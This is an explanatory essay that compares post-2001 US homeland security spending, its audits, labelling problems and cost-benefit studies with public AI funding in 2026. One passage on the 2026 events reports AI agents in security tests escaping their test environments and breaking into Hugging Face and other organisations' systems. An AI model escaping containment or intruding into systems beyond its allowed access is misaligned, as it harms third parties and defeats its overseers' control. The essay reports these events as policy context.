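# Lessons from post-2001 homeland security spending for rapid public investment in AI

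## The spending surge after 2001 and the public AI money compared with it

The homeland security surge was a rapid rise in United States spending on domestic counterterrorism. It started in fiscal year 2002, which began three weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Yearly spending doubled within a year and had more than quadrupled by 2009. Auditors, economists, legislators and scientists have since tried to work out what the money bought. Governments are now spending large sums on artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2026 a series of security incidents led people in Washington to ask for more money quickly. Those who vote on, spend and audit the AI money may be able to learn from the earlier surge, but the comparison needs testing because terrorism and AI are different hazards and most public AI money is not spent on safety.

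### How the surge began and how large it grew

On September 11 al-Qaeda hijackers crashed four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. A week later someone began mailing anthrax spores to news organisations and then to two US senators, and five people died. Officials who had been thinking about aircraft now had to plan for the post, hospitals, ports and almost any crowded place.

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in November 2002, and it opened early the next year with much of its money and staff drawn from existing agencies. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) estimated in 2003 that ten agencies had transferred $38.3 billion and the equivalent of 181,875 full-time staff. *Counterterrorism Spending*, a 2018 tally by a nonpartisan study group, cites that estimate. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, convened the group because nobody had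 a reliable total of counterterrorism spending. A chart of the DHS budget alone would show an increase of tens of billions of dollars in 2003, even though that money came from existing agencies.

Government-wide totals avoid that problem. The study group took most of them from OMB's yearly reports to Congress. The totals are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | $ billion | Fiscal year | $ billion | Fiscal year | $ billion |
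|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 (before the attacks) | 15.9 | 2007 | 60.6 | 2013 | 66.3 |
| 2002 | 32.9 | 2008 | 65.0 | 2014 | 66.7 |
| 2003 | 42.4 | 2009 | 74.0 | 2015 | 72.9 |
| 2004 | 40.7 | 2010 | 70.5 | 2016 | 71.7 |
| 2005 | 54.3 | 2011 | 67.0 | 2017 | 70.5 |
| 2006 | 54.3 | 2012 | 68.6 | | |

Spending rose from $15.9 billion in 2001 to a peak of $74 billion in 2009. It then stayed above $66 billion, four times the 2001 level, through 2017. The series ends that year because Congress replaced OMB's homeland security report with one on cybersecurity. The group estimates that homeland security, the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and related foreign aid together cost $2.8 trillion from 2002 to 2017, with homeland security making up about a third of the total.

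DHS accounted for only 51 percent of homeland security spending. The Defense Department had 24 percent, most of it for guarding its own bases and installations. The Department of Health and Human Services had 7 percent, mainly for catastrophic threats and emergency preparedness, and the Justice Department had 6 percent, for investigation and law enforcement. DHS also does work unrelated to terrorism, so its budget only partly overlaps with homeland security spending.

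### Where the money went and who checks it

The money went through three channels. Some paid for staff at federal agencies, such as the airport screeners whom Congress put on the federal payroll in late 2001. Some paid companies for equipment such as baggage scanners, border cameras and radiation detectors. The rest went to states and cities as grants, including the Urban Areas Security Initiative (UASI), for cities thought to be at high risk, and support for fusion centers, where police and other agencies pool information. Each channel carries a different risk. Staff have to be paid every year, even if the threat fades. An equipment contract can lock in a design before anyone has tested it. States and cities often choose what to buy with federal grants, so Congress has less direct control over the purchases.

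Federal money also passes through several stages before it buys anything. The president requests a sum. Congress may authorise a programme, usually with a spending ceiling, but must appropriate the money separately. The agency then makes an obligation, a legal commitment to pay, when it signs a contract or awards a grant, and it pays later. Politicians tend to announce sums at the start of this process, while auditors can judge results only near the end. The yearly totals in the table are budget authority, the permission to make obligations.

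Four kinds of government body oversee the spending. OMB assembles the president's request and, until 2017, compiled the homeland security crosscut, a table that adds up spending on one purpose across all agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits programmes for Congress. Each large department also has an inspector general, an independent auditor and investigator who works inside it. Congressional committees decide how to act on the findings and can cut, delay or attach conditions to the next year's money.

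The arrangement still works much the same way. One example is the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which accompanies the bill that funds, among other things, the main US office for testing AI models. Under the bill, agencies must notify the committee as soon as they find a programme running more than 10 percent over cost. Five inspectors general must review grants and contracts. GAO reports twice a year on large NASA projects and big research facilities. Most importantly, because audits change nothing if appropriators don't read them, the committee wrote that it had used such reviews in setting its recommendations.

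But funding for oversight does not always grow with funding for the programmes. The Department of Energy's request for fiscal 2027, set out in its *Budget in Brief* (2026), would give a new AI and quantum office $1.2 billion and cut the inspector general's budget by 14 percent, from $90 million to $77.4 million.

### Four terms for judging the results

Waste is spending that buys nothing useful, or that far exceeds the value of what it buys. DHS spent about $1 billion on SBInet, a system of camera and radar towers for the Mexican border, and cancelled it in 2011, when it covered 53 miles.

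Mission creep is the drift of a programme from its stated purpose to other uses. Many fusion centers, opened to share intelligence about terrorism, also took on ordinary crime and natural disasters. This was not necessarily wasteful, since local police may have badly needed the help. But helping to catch car thieves does not show that a fusion center prevents attacks.

Lasting capability means people, skills, equipment and procedures that still work after the special funding ends. A hardened cockpit door is about as clear an example as there is, because it keeps protecting the pilots without a new appropriation. The Stimson Center group pointed out, however, that airlines pay for the extra fuel needed to carry its weight.

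Label-driven budgeting is describing existing or loosely related spending by a politically favoured name so that it gets or keeps money. From 2011 a law capped most of the spending that Congress votes each year but exempted war costs. By the study group's count, Defense Department spending that carried the war label but was unrelated to the wars grew from $10 billion in fiscal 2014 to $18 billion in 2017. Some of this spending may have been sensible, but the label made the counterterrorism total less informative. A useful measure in such cases would be additionality, the share of labelled spending that would not have happened without the new programme.

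### Public money for AI in late 2026

Public AI money serves three purposes that headlines often lump together. Safety spending is meant to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. Adoption spending puts AI to use in government or public services. The rest pays for research and the computers needed for it. The amounts differ greatly, and people can use alarm about safety to ask for any of them.

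The main US AI safety body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary refocused it on national security and foreign AI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its current funding at $11.0 million and the request for fiscal 2027 at $28.0 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts current funding at $15 million, because it includes a government loan for technology projects, and the request at $27 million. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its duties and $84 million for all of them. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law, but the bill would authorise only $20 million a year through 2032 (Roll Call,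 2026), less than the administration requested for the first of those years.

The UK gives its AI Security Institute a far larger share of the national budget than the United States gives its own testing body, CAISI. IFP calculated that matching the UK's share would give CAISI $850 million a year, more than fifty times what it has. That multiple compares shares of two very unequal budgets, so it overstates the gap in actual staff and computers.

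Even CAISI's small budget is not purely for safety. Of the five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for the centre in March, two concern secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries, two concern spreading its use at home and abroad, and one concerns tracking competition with China. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes an increase only for AI, from $56 million to $73 million with 34 more posts, and cuts to quantum science, biotechnology and basic measurement. This gives the offices facing cuts a reason to describe their work as AI, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

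Adoption spending is much larger and harder to measure. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, found $7.2 billion in obligations and $91.8 billion in potential value in federal contracts that mention AI, so estimates vary widely depending on which measure is used.

The best-known research programme is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 to double scientific productivity within a decade using AI. The Department of Energy leads it. For fiscal 2027 the White House asked for $1.2 billion to support seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. According to a footnote in the department's budget, this money would come from 2021 infrastructure law funds that the department had not yet obligated. The same budget would cut the Office of Science, the department's main funder of basic research,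 by $1.1 billion. Overall, the department's science lines would grow by only $99 million, or about 1 percent, so the $1.2 billion is a poor measure of how much more science the country would get. These figures do not prove that money moved from laboratories to supercomputers. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who directs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

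*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion for the new office. A Senate draft would allow at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. As of November 23, Congress had not passed a final figure, and the laboratories were running on the previous year's funding until December 11. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission, and companies have committed another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar contributions. Committed money has not necessarily been obligated, and some of the agencies' share may be for work they would have done anyway. The name is also changing. By October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) was presenting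 the latest awards as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". Those awards brought the first year's total to 297 projects.

Europe's largest plan is also for computing. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the EU intends to have seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, at a cost of about €30 billion. Here, too, the contracts have not yet been signed.

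### The events of 2026 behind the calls for fast spending

The releases of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caused alarm even though no accident had occurred, because both models were markedly better than earlier ones at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. According to IFP, officials in Washington hastily assembled a task force, financial regulators held an impromptu meeting with bank chiefs, and a federal cybersecurity agency still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. IFP bases its case for the $84 million on this hurried response and on the administration having prepared its request for CAISI before either model came out.

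In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had also escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. The political response borrowed much from the years after 2001. Within days, members of Congress proposed letting Homeland Security shut down advanced AI models (Sweezy, 2026, *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*). On September 30, a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds pressed the administration for federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026,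 *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety caucus in November, citing both companies' incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

Most of these people were asking for powers, tests and information, which cost money only indirectly. The boldest request for money came from outside this group, in Suresh Garimella's Washington Examiner article *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (2026). It opened with the Hugging Face breach and asked Congress for the full $1.2 billion for Genesis in fiscal 2027 and at least $3 billion a year after that. Garimella is president of the University of Arizona and chairs an advisory subcommittee on Genesis, so he knows the programme well and universities like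 his stand to gain from it. He argued that Genesis would show how to build AI with security designed in from the start, but he mostly wanted the money for connected supercomputers, datasets, research teams and fellowships. Those may be worth buying, though a containment failure is at best a weak reason to buy them.

The comparison with 2001 is weakest in the scale of spending on AI safety. Homeland security spending rose by $17 billion in fiscal 2002, while the administration has requested an increase of $17 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027. If any public spending on AI resembles the surge after September 11, it is the money for defence contracts and computing centres. In safety testing, too little money is at least as real a worry as money badly spent.

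## Counting the money by its label

The $17 billion rise in homeland security spending in fiscal 2002 and the later figures in the series are estimates, because Congress votes money into accounts and many accounts pay for several kinds of work. According to GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (2006), more than 200 accounts across 32 agencies and the District of Columbia paid for some homeland security. The Coast Guard used one operating account both to guard ports and to break ice for shipping. The account's total was public, but how much of it was spent on counterterrorism was a matter of judgment.

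Such judgments can change a total a great deal. An earlier audit under the same main title, GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (2002), found that money designated for combating terrorism at home and abroad rose 276 percent between fiscal 2001 and 2002. New money accounted for 170 percentage points of that. The other 106 came from a wider definition, because after the attacks OMB began to count work such as aviation and transportation security. The change was reasonable, since a count of counterterrorism spending in 2002 should include airport security. But treating the whole increase as new money would overstate the growth by about 60 percent.

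### How the US crosscut worked

Congress wanted a count even before the attacks, and a 1997 law required OMB to report each year on funding to combat terrorism. In 2002, section 889 of the Homeland Security Act, the law that created DHS, replaced that report with an analysis of homeland security funding in the president's budget. OMB had to break the money down by agency, by budget function (a broad field such as agriculture or health) and by initiative area. OMB used six missions from the national homeland security strategy, such as border and transportation security, as the initiative areas. The law took its definition of homeland security funding from a June 2002 OMB report, which covered activities to detect, deter, protect against and respond to terrorist attacks within the United States.

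OMB gave agencies this definition and let them decide which of their activities fit it. GAO examined seven agencies that accounted for about 90 percent of the money requested for combating terrorism in fiscal 2006, and found that they used different methods, ranging from formulas to something closer to a staff discussion.

| Agency or office | How it arrived at a figure |
|---|---|
| Defense Department | OMB staff went through the department's budget data and picked out what fitted the definition |
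| General Services Administration, which runs federal buildings | 5 percent of new construction and 1 percent of major repairs, plus items such as windows that limit flying glass |
| Secret Service, part of DHS | All protective work and 75 percent of investigative work |
| Department of Energy | Staff decided whether each activity fitted, then counted its whole budget |
| Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, part of the Agriculture Department | Staff asked six questions about each activity and counted its whole budget if any one applied |

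The General Services Administration used a formula to estimate its homeland security spending at $79.2 million for fiscal 2006, but it made no estimate for leased buildings, on which it planned to spend $4 billion. If security made up just 2 percent of that amount, the agency's figure would have doubled.

Fixed percentages also tie the homeland security figure to the agency's total budget. If Congress gave the Secret Service more money to investigate counterfeiting, three quarters of it would count as homeland security. Something similar may have happened on a larger scale. In the Stimson Center's figures, border and transportation security took 42 percent of homeland security money in 2002 and 43 percent in 2017, and the protection of critical infrastructure took 30 percent in both years. The study group noticed that some agencies' figures tended to rise and fall with overall spending, and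 it suspected bureaucratic inertia. The country's priorities may have stayed the same for fifteen years, but fixed formulas would produce much the same pattern even if priorities had changed.

Some spending served two purposes, so no method could have classified it cleanly. The General Services Administration was upgrading fire alarms to broadcast instructions to leave during a fire or stay inside during a terrorist attack. DHS gave grants for chemical protection suits, which firefighters could wear at a fuel spill or after a dirty bomb. Officials had to choose which purpose to emphasise, much as an agency must today when it buys office software with an AI feature.

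Some errors lowered the total. The Department of Energy was helping Russia turn surplus plutonium into fuel for commercial reactors, which would make it unusable in nuclear weapons. This arguably kept bomb material away from future terrorists, but the department left the money out because the plutonium was already well protected. It told GAO that the decision was a judgment call. An agency trying to claim as much as possible could easily have included the money.

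OMB staff reviewed the agencies' choices every year but had no written guidance. OMB also left Project BioShield, a $5.6 billion programme to develop and buy medical defences against terrorism, out of its yearly comparisons because it thought the large sums would distort them. GAO's total for fiscal 2005 therefore excludes BioShield and comes to $46 billion, while the Stimson Center's later series gives $54.3 billion for the same year. BioShield explains at most $2.5 billion of the difference, and later revisions may explain the rest. The difference, roughly $8 billion, is larger than most of the yearly changes in the series.

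### What GAO asked for and did not get

The crosscut reported only budget authority, and in 2002 GAO asked OMB to report obligations too. If Congress gave an agency $100 million for radiation detectors last year and the agency has so far signed contracts for $40 million, a committee that sees only the budget authority would not know to ask about the other $60 million. That money might cover part of this year's request, or it might be a sign that the programme is in trouble.

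OMB staff doubted that the obligation figures would be worth the effort. Their database recorded obligations by programme, and the programmes did not match terrorism activities, so someone would have to collect the figures separately. They later added that most agencies had obligated most of their money by the end of the year anyway. GAO replied that OMB's own examiners used obligation data to judge agencies' requests, and that members of Congress would find the data useful for the same reason.

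GAO estimated in 2006 that between $2 billion and $3.4 billion of homeland security money from fiscal 2002 to 2004 might still have been unobligated. That is 2 or 3 percent of the roughly $116 billion for those years, so OMB was probably right that most of the money moved quickly. But $2 billion would have interested a committee looking for savings, and an average doesn't show which programmes were slow to obligate their money.

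GAO also wanted performance measures for each agency and for the government as a whole, so that Congress could see whether the extra money had improved anything. By 2006, four of the seven agencies had such measures. The Department of Energy aimed to replace, upgrade or recertify 15 percent of its emergency response equipment by 2009. DHS tracked the share of foreign nationals entering the country whose biometric and biographic details it already had on file. GAO classed both as output measures, which record what an agency did. An outcome measure would record whether the work achieved its purpose. Having every visitor's details on file would not have shown DHS whether it was stopping the people it wanted to stop.

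Nobody had written government-wide measures, and OMB had no timetable for them. In all, three of the 2002 recommendations had still not been carried out more than three years later. OMB offered only to consider reporting obligations for selected multi-year accounts. Two other recommendations had lapsed because section 889 repealed the reporting law behind them. One was for OMB to publish its reports on time, since they had been coming out in late spring and summer, when Congress was already well into its budget decisions. Moving the count into the president's budget largely solved that problem. The other was for OMB to analyse duplication between programmes, which the 1997 law had required but OMB had not done. The repeal removed that requirement.

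Section 889 also dropped overseas spending from the count. OMB kept collecting those figures from agencies but stopped checking them after fiscal 2003. When GAO published them in 2006, OMB objected that they might be unreliable because it had not reviewed them. GAO suggested that Congress consider reinstating the requirement for a reviewed overseas total. By April 2010 Congress had taken no action, and GAO lists the suggestion as closed and not implemented.

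### The $2.8 trillion total and the war account

The Stimson Center's group had to build its total from material of this kind, combining OMB's homeland security reports with the Defense Department's reports on war spending and a State Department database of foreign aid. War and emergency money for the Defense Department made up $1.7 trillion, or 60 percent, of the $2.8 trillion total. The rest was $979 billion for homeland security, $138 billion in war-related spending by the State Department and the US aid agency, and about $12 billion in other counterterrorism aid.

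The decision to count all spending on the wars affected the total most, because it included the war in Iraq, which the Bush administration had justified by pointing to weapons of mass destruction. Someone who thinks the invasion of Iraq had little to do with terrorism could use the same figures and reach a much smaller total.

The group acknowledged that its estimate could be too high or too low. It left out most classified spending, everything states and cities paid for themselves, and spending on forces with more than one use, such as about $8 billion a year in the Special Operations Command's ordinary budget. It also counted everything in the war account, even though by 2017 a good part of that had nothing to do with the wars.

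This relabelling worked through the exemption for war costs in the Budget Control Act of 2011. The act capped defence and domestic spending separately, with automatic cuts if either cap was exceeded. When routine Pentagon costs would not fit under the defence cap, the administration and Congress could designate them as war costs, which freed the same amount of room in the ordinary budget. In 2015 Congress wrote into law a target of $74 billion a year in war-designated money for fiscal 2016 and 2017, more than the Defense and State departments were known to need. In September 2016 the Defense Department acknowledged that some $30 billion of its war spending was for needs that would outlast the wars or were unrelated to them.

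Non-war spending in the Defense Department's war account grew from $10 billion in fiscal 2014 to $18 billion in 2017, or from 12 percent of the account to 22 percent. The caps cannot fully explain this spending, because the group's own figures show $12 billion of it in 2008, three years before the caps existed. But the account was then more than twice as large, so the share was only 6 percent.

Even the rest of the account was not all for fighting terrorism. In 2016 it included $800 million to increase the American military presence in Europe after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the administration asked for $3.4 billion for the same purpose in 2017. Because the group counted the whole account, its counterterrorism total includes money meant to deter Russia.

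The non-war items add up to $107 billion over the whole period, less than 4 percent of $2.8 trillion, so removing them would hardly change the total. They matter far more when comparing one year with the next. The Defense Department's war account grew by almost $24 billion between 2016 and 2017, and about a third of that growth was non-war spending.

The group wanted Congress to vote on war money separately and to count only programmes whose primary purpose was to prevent, reduce or respond to terrorist attacks. That rule would exclude the fire alarms. It would help less with the Coast Guard, where one account pays for both port security and ice-breaking and neither is obviously secondary.

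When the group published its proposals in 2018, Congress had already switched the crosscut to cybersecurity through section 630 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2017. Congress changed the label but kept the format, so the U.S. Code still requires a breakdown by function, agency and initiative area. OMB's *Cybersecurity Funding*, a chapter of the fiscal 2019 budget, put the new total at $15 billion across the Defense Department and 76 civilian agencies. The total excluded some sensitive activities, and OMB expected to keep refining the definitions.

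The new count was better in one respect, because OMB compared agencies' claims with their separate reports on technology investments, a check that did not depend on the label. But the change broke the homeland security series after sixteen years. The National Counterterrorism Center had coordinated another count that might have filled the gap, but its database is classified.

### Canada's unexplained C$3.1 billion

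Canada looked better placed to track its spending, because its government labelled the money when allocating it. After the 2001 attacks it set up the Public Security and Anti-Terrorism Initiative, whose five objectives ranged from keeping terrorists out of the country to easing relations with the United States. Between 2001 and 2009 the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that approves spending, allocated C$12.9 billion to 35 departments and agencies. From 2003 they had to report on the money to the board's staff, the Treasury Board Secretariat. Fraser (2005) told members of parliament in *Opening Statement to the Standing Committee on Public Accounts* that her audit office had examined in 2004 how the government allocated the money and monitored the spending.

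In April 2013 a later auditor general, Michael Ferguson, found that departments had reported spending C$9.8 billion and that nobody had the information to explain the other C$3.1 billion (Auditor General of Canada, 2013). Most departments had sent in their reports, but the Secretariat had never turned them into the summaries it was supposed to give the Treasury Board. It had received C$2.75 million over five years for the monitoring, according to the Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2013), the transcript of a hearing two days after the audit came out. Its database recorded whether a department had moved money to another purpose, but not how much. In 2010 the Treasury Board let the Secretariat stop collecting the reports.

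People soon began to say that the government had lost $3 billion. *Auditor General of Canada says $3.1 billion in funding to combat terrorism* (Duhaime, 2013), a lawyer's summary of the audit, listed three possibilities: departments might never have spent the money, might have spent it on security without recording it properly, or might have spent it on something else. Ferguson told the committee that he had seen nothing to cause concern but could not give the assurance of a full audit. Gerry Byrne, an opposition member, reminded him of an earlier case in which money for border infrastructure had paid for gazebos 200 kilometres from the border, and asked whether there was a risk of something similar here. Ferguson agreed that there was, because he did not have enough information to rule it out.

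Tony Clement, the Treasury Board minister, replied that all the money was in the Public Accounts, the government's annual financial statements. Maclean's, in *A $3.1 billion question* (2013), asked the auditor general's office whether it could have traced the money there. The office answered that most of this spending did not have a separate line in the accounts, and that much of the older detail had been archived and was unavailable. Clement's office agreed that the accounts used different categories. Both sides were right, because a department can properly record a payment as salaries or equipment without the accounts showing that it was anti-terrorism money.

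The Treasury Board Secretariat then went back to the departments and reconstructed the figures. Its *Public Security and Anti-Terrorism Initiative*, published later in 2013, put the gap at C$2,987 million and divided it into eight categories.

| What happened to the money | C$ million | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Departments spent it but did not include it in the special reports | 1,302.9 | C$510 million for military capacity and deployments to Afghanistan |
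| Departments got approval to move it to years after 2008–09 | 507.8 | C$107.5 million for border infrastructure |
| Departments returned it unspent | 455.6 | C$132.6 million from the air transport security authority |
| Departments reallocated it to other work | 265.7 | C$49.2 million at the food inspection agency |
| Departments carried it forward under ordinary budget rules | 228.1 | C$33.5 million for arming border guards |
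| Other reasons | 94.2 | C$26 million that the government had allocated twice for ship-tracking projects |
| The government cut it in savings exercises | 69.8 | C$20.6 million from a radar project |
| Departments transferred it to other organisations | 63.2 | Money that Transport Canada passed to the Canadian Space Agency |

The largest part of the gap, 44 percent, was spending that departments had left out of the special reports, often because the Secretariat had exempted them. Another quarter had moved to later years. About C$525 million was money that departments had returned or the government had cut, so it could not have been wasted, although departments returned some of it because projects were running late.

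Reallocation comes closest to what the critics feared, and it amounted to about 2 percent of the C$12.9 billion. Senior officials were allowed to move money within their mandates, and some went to other security programmes. The food inspection agency moved money from surveillance, border controls and avian flu to work that included plant, animal and food inspection. The Secretariat called this security-related, but as with the fire alarm, a stricter accountant might have disagreed.

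The reconstruction warrants caution because the Secretariat was explaining a gap in its own records, relied largely on what departments told it, and stressed that the exercise was not a financial audit. It had only draft documents for a customs agency that no longer existed. Still, it checked departments' answers against its other records and the Public Accounts, and expressed reasonable confidence in its figures for more than 99 percent of the money. The biggest items are also specific enough for someone else to check. It seems very unlikely that any large part of the C$3 billion was stolen.

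Even the better-documented C$9.8 billion may not have been well spent. Duhaime noted that the initiative had paid to renovate housing for married personnel at a military base in Manitoba, and for a security expert to help a foreign country with a sporting event. She thought neither fitted the initiative's five objectives. The Auditor General of Canada found the reported projects consistent with the initiative's broad objectives, but one of those was to protect Canada's infrastructure, which could cover a great deal of spending.

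### From totals to results

A good tally can show roughly how much a government spent and which purposes it favoured, but not whether the spending worked. It can also expose relabelling if someone keeps the old definition for comparison. GAO could separate new money from redefinition in 2002 because it had OMB's reports from before and after the change.

The Stimson Center's group recognised this and did not try to evaluate performance. It noted that jihadist attacks had killed 100 people in the United States since September 11, 2001, or about six a year, while fentanyl killed more than 20,000 in 2016 alone. Some analysts conclude from such figures that much of the $2.8 trillion was wasted. Others reply that so few people died because the spending worked, or that counting deaths misses the psychological harm of terrorism. Knowing the total doesn't resolve their disagreement, which is about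 how many attacks would have happened without the spending.

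## Cost-benefit models of the spending increase

Nobody can count the attacks that would have happened without the increase in homeland security spending. John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer, therefore used break-even analysis, which calculates how much harm a measure must prevent for its benefits to equal its cost. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they estimated how many attacks the United States would have had to face for the whole increase to pay for itself, and asked whether that number was plausible. They revised the figures in an economics journal three years later. Both times they concluded that the increase was too large.

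### The calculation

The method uses four variables: the loss from a successful attack, the likelihood of one, the share of the risk that the security measures remove, and what the measures cost each year. Multiplying the first three gives the benefit. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the break-even point:

attacks per year needed without the measures = annual cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

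In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) put the extra spending at $75 billion a year and assumed that it halved the risk. They valued the damage from the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people, injured hundreds and disrupted business for days, at about $500 million. Halving the risk of one such attack is therefore worth $250 million. For the benefits to equal the cost, terrorists would have had to carry out 300 such attacks a year ($75 billion divided by $250 million), or almost one a day, in the absence of any security measures.

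The new spending would have to stop half of the 300 attacks, or 150. Mueller and Stewart assumed that pre-2001 security and a more watchful public would stop another 45 percent, and the remaining 5 percent would succeed.

The table shows how the break-even point moves with the size of the attack and the share of risk removed.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Spending removes 10% of the risk | 50% | 90% |
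|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 7,500 a year | 1,500 a year | 833 a year |
| Boston bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 1,500 a year | 300 a year | 167 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 150 a year | 30 a year | 17 a year |
| September 11, 2001 | $200 billion | about 4 a year | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 2.4 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 7 years | 1 every 12 years |
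| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 7 years | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 60 years |

The size of the attack affects the result far more than the effectiveness of the measures does. Going from 10 percent to 90 percent effectiveness changes the result ninefold, while going from Fort Hood to Grand Central changes it 50,000-fold. The number of attacks that the spending itself must stop is $75 billion divided by the loss per attack, whatever the assumed effectiveness. For attacks like Boston, that number is 150.

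The same arithmetic applies to a realistic mix of large and small attacks. If the spending halves the risk, it breaks even when terrorism would otherwise cost an average of $150 billion a year. An attack like September 11 every twenty years would account for $10 billion of that, and a 1 percent yearly chance of the Grand Central bomb for $50 billion.

In an earlier version of the argument, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) assumed that the spending removed 45 percent of the risk. They wrote that to justify its cost, it would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year costing $100 million each, more than four a day. But 1,667 is the number of attacks that would have to be attempted without the spending, which would need to stop 45 percent of them, or 750. The mistake more than doubled the most striking number in the article, but the conclusion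 stands because two attacks a day is still wildly implausible. The 2014 version distinguishes between the two quantities.

### What the $75 billion covers

Of the $75 billion (in 2010 dollars), about $50 billion is the rise in federal homeland security spending since 2001. That figure comes from OMB's crosscut, so it depends on the agencies' judgment calls. Another $15 billion is Mueller and Stewart's own estimate of extra intelligence spending on domestic threats, and $10 billion is extra spending by states and cities.

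Mueller and Stewart called the total very conservative because it leaves out private spending and indirect costs. For 2009, they estimated that companies spent an extra $10 billion on security and that the surge imposed $47 billion in less visible costs. The $47 billion consisted of $10 billion for the time passengers lost in airport queues, $4 billion in terrorism insurance premiums, $30 billion in lost output and consumer welfare, and $3 billion for road deaths. Longer waits at airports led some people to drive instead of taking short flights, which caused 500 or more extra deaths a year, according to one study. Including all these costs would raise the total to $132 billion and the Boston threshold from 300 attacks a year to 528. These figures still exclude the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

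The estimate is less generous on the benefit side, because it counts only reductions in terrorism, and some purchases, such as the chemical protection suits, had other uses. But those uses alone can't justify the increase. Even if a fifth of the $75 billion had fully paid for itself in ordinary emergencies, the break-even threshold would still be 240 Boston-sized attacks a year.

Mueller and Stewart's loss figures are mostly high, which favours the spending. Most estimates of the losses from the London bombings, which killed 52 people, or the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which killed 191, are around $2 billion or $3 billion, but Mueller and Stewart used $5 billion. For September 11 they counted $20 billion for the lives lost, $30 billion for physical damage and between $70 billion and $140 billion for lost economic output, then rounded the total up to $200 billion.

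Other rich countries increased their spending by much less. Mueller and Stewart put the British increase at $5 billion a year, or $80 a person against $244 in the United States. The British increase would break even if it prevented a little over two London-sized attacks a year, or one $200 billion attack every twenty years. That threshold is one-fifteenth of the American one, mostly because Britain has about a fifth as many people, so the threefold gap in spending per person is the fairer comparison. Even the British threshold seemed too high to Mueller and Stewart, because Britain had seen barely two attacks or serious attempts on that scale in a decade.

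### Which measures were worth their cost

A cost-benefit verdict on $75 billion of combined spending is weak evidence about any one item in it. Some items may have been excellent value and others worthless, and Mueller and Stewart found examples of both. Hardened cockpit doors, which block the method used in the costliest terrorist attack in history, passed their cost-benefit test, as did a programme that trains volunteer pilots to carry firearms.

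The FBI's counterterrorism work, at about $3 billion a year, was a closer call. Mueller and Stewart assumed, generously by their own account, that it removed 90 percent of the risk. It would then break even with six or seven Boston-sized attacks a year, six or seven London-sized attacks a decade, or one September 11 every sixty years. They left readers to judge whether that was plausible, but they clearly preferred the FBI to the air marshals and full-body scanners, which together cost nearly as much. Agents can move from one threat to another, while a scanner only helps against someone carrying a weapon or a bomb onto an aircraft. Mueller and Stewart thought scanners added almost nothing to existing checks.

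Protecting ordinary buildings was the least cost-effective measure. Mueller and Stewart estimated that protecting a standard office building would be worth the cost only if a sizeable attack on it were a thousand times more likely than it was.

The pair later extended the approach to policing, intelligence and aversion to risk in *Chasing Ghosts* (2016) and applied it to aviation security in *Are We Safe Enough?* (2018), according to the Mershon Center (2026), the research centre at Ohio State University where Mueller works.

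### The National Research Council's review

Mueller and Stewart, two outside academics, had to make these estimates because DHS had published almost none. They searched its documents extensively and found only one numerical estimate of how much a measure reduced risk. When GAO asked for a full cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, DHS agreed that the study would be useful but said it would burden the agency's resources. Mueller and Stewart estimated that the study would take a few skilled analysts a year at most.

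Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to examine how DHS analysed risk. A committee studied six of the department's models and processes in detail. Its report, *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), described the work on floods, earthquakes and hurricanes as near the state of the art, but advised "only low confidence" in most of the rest.

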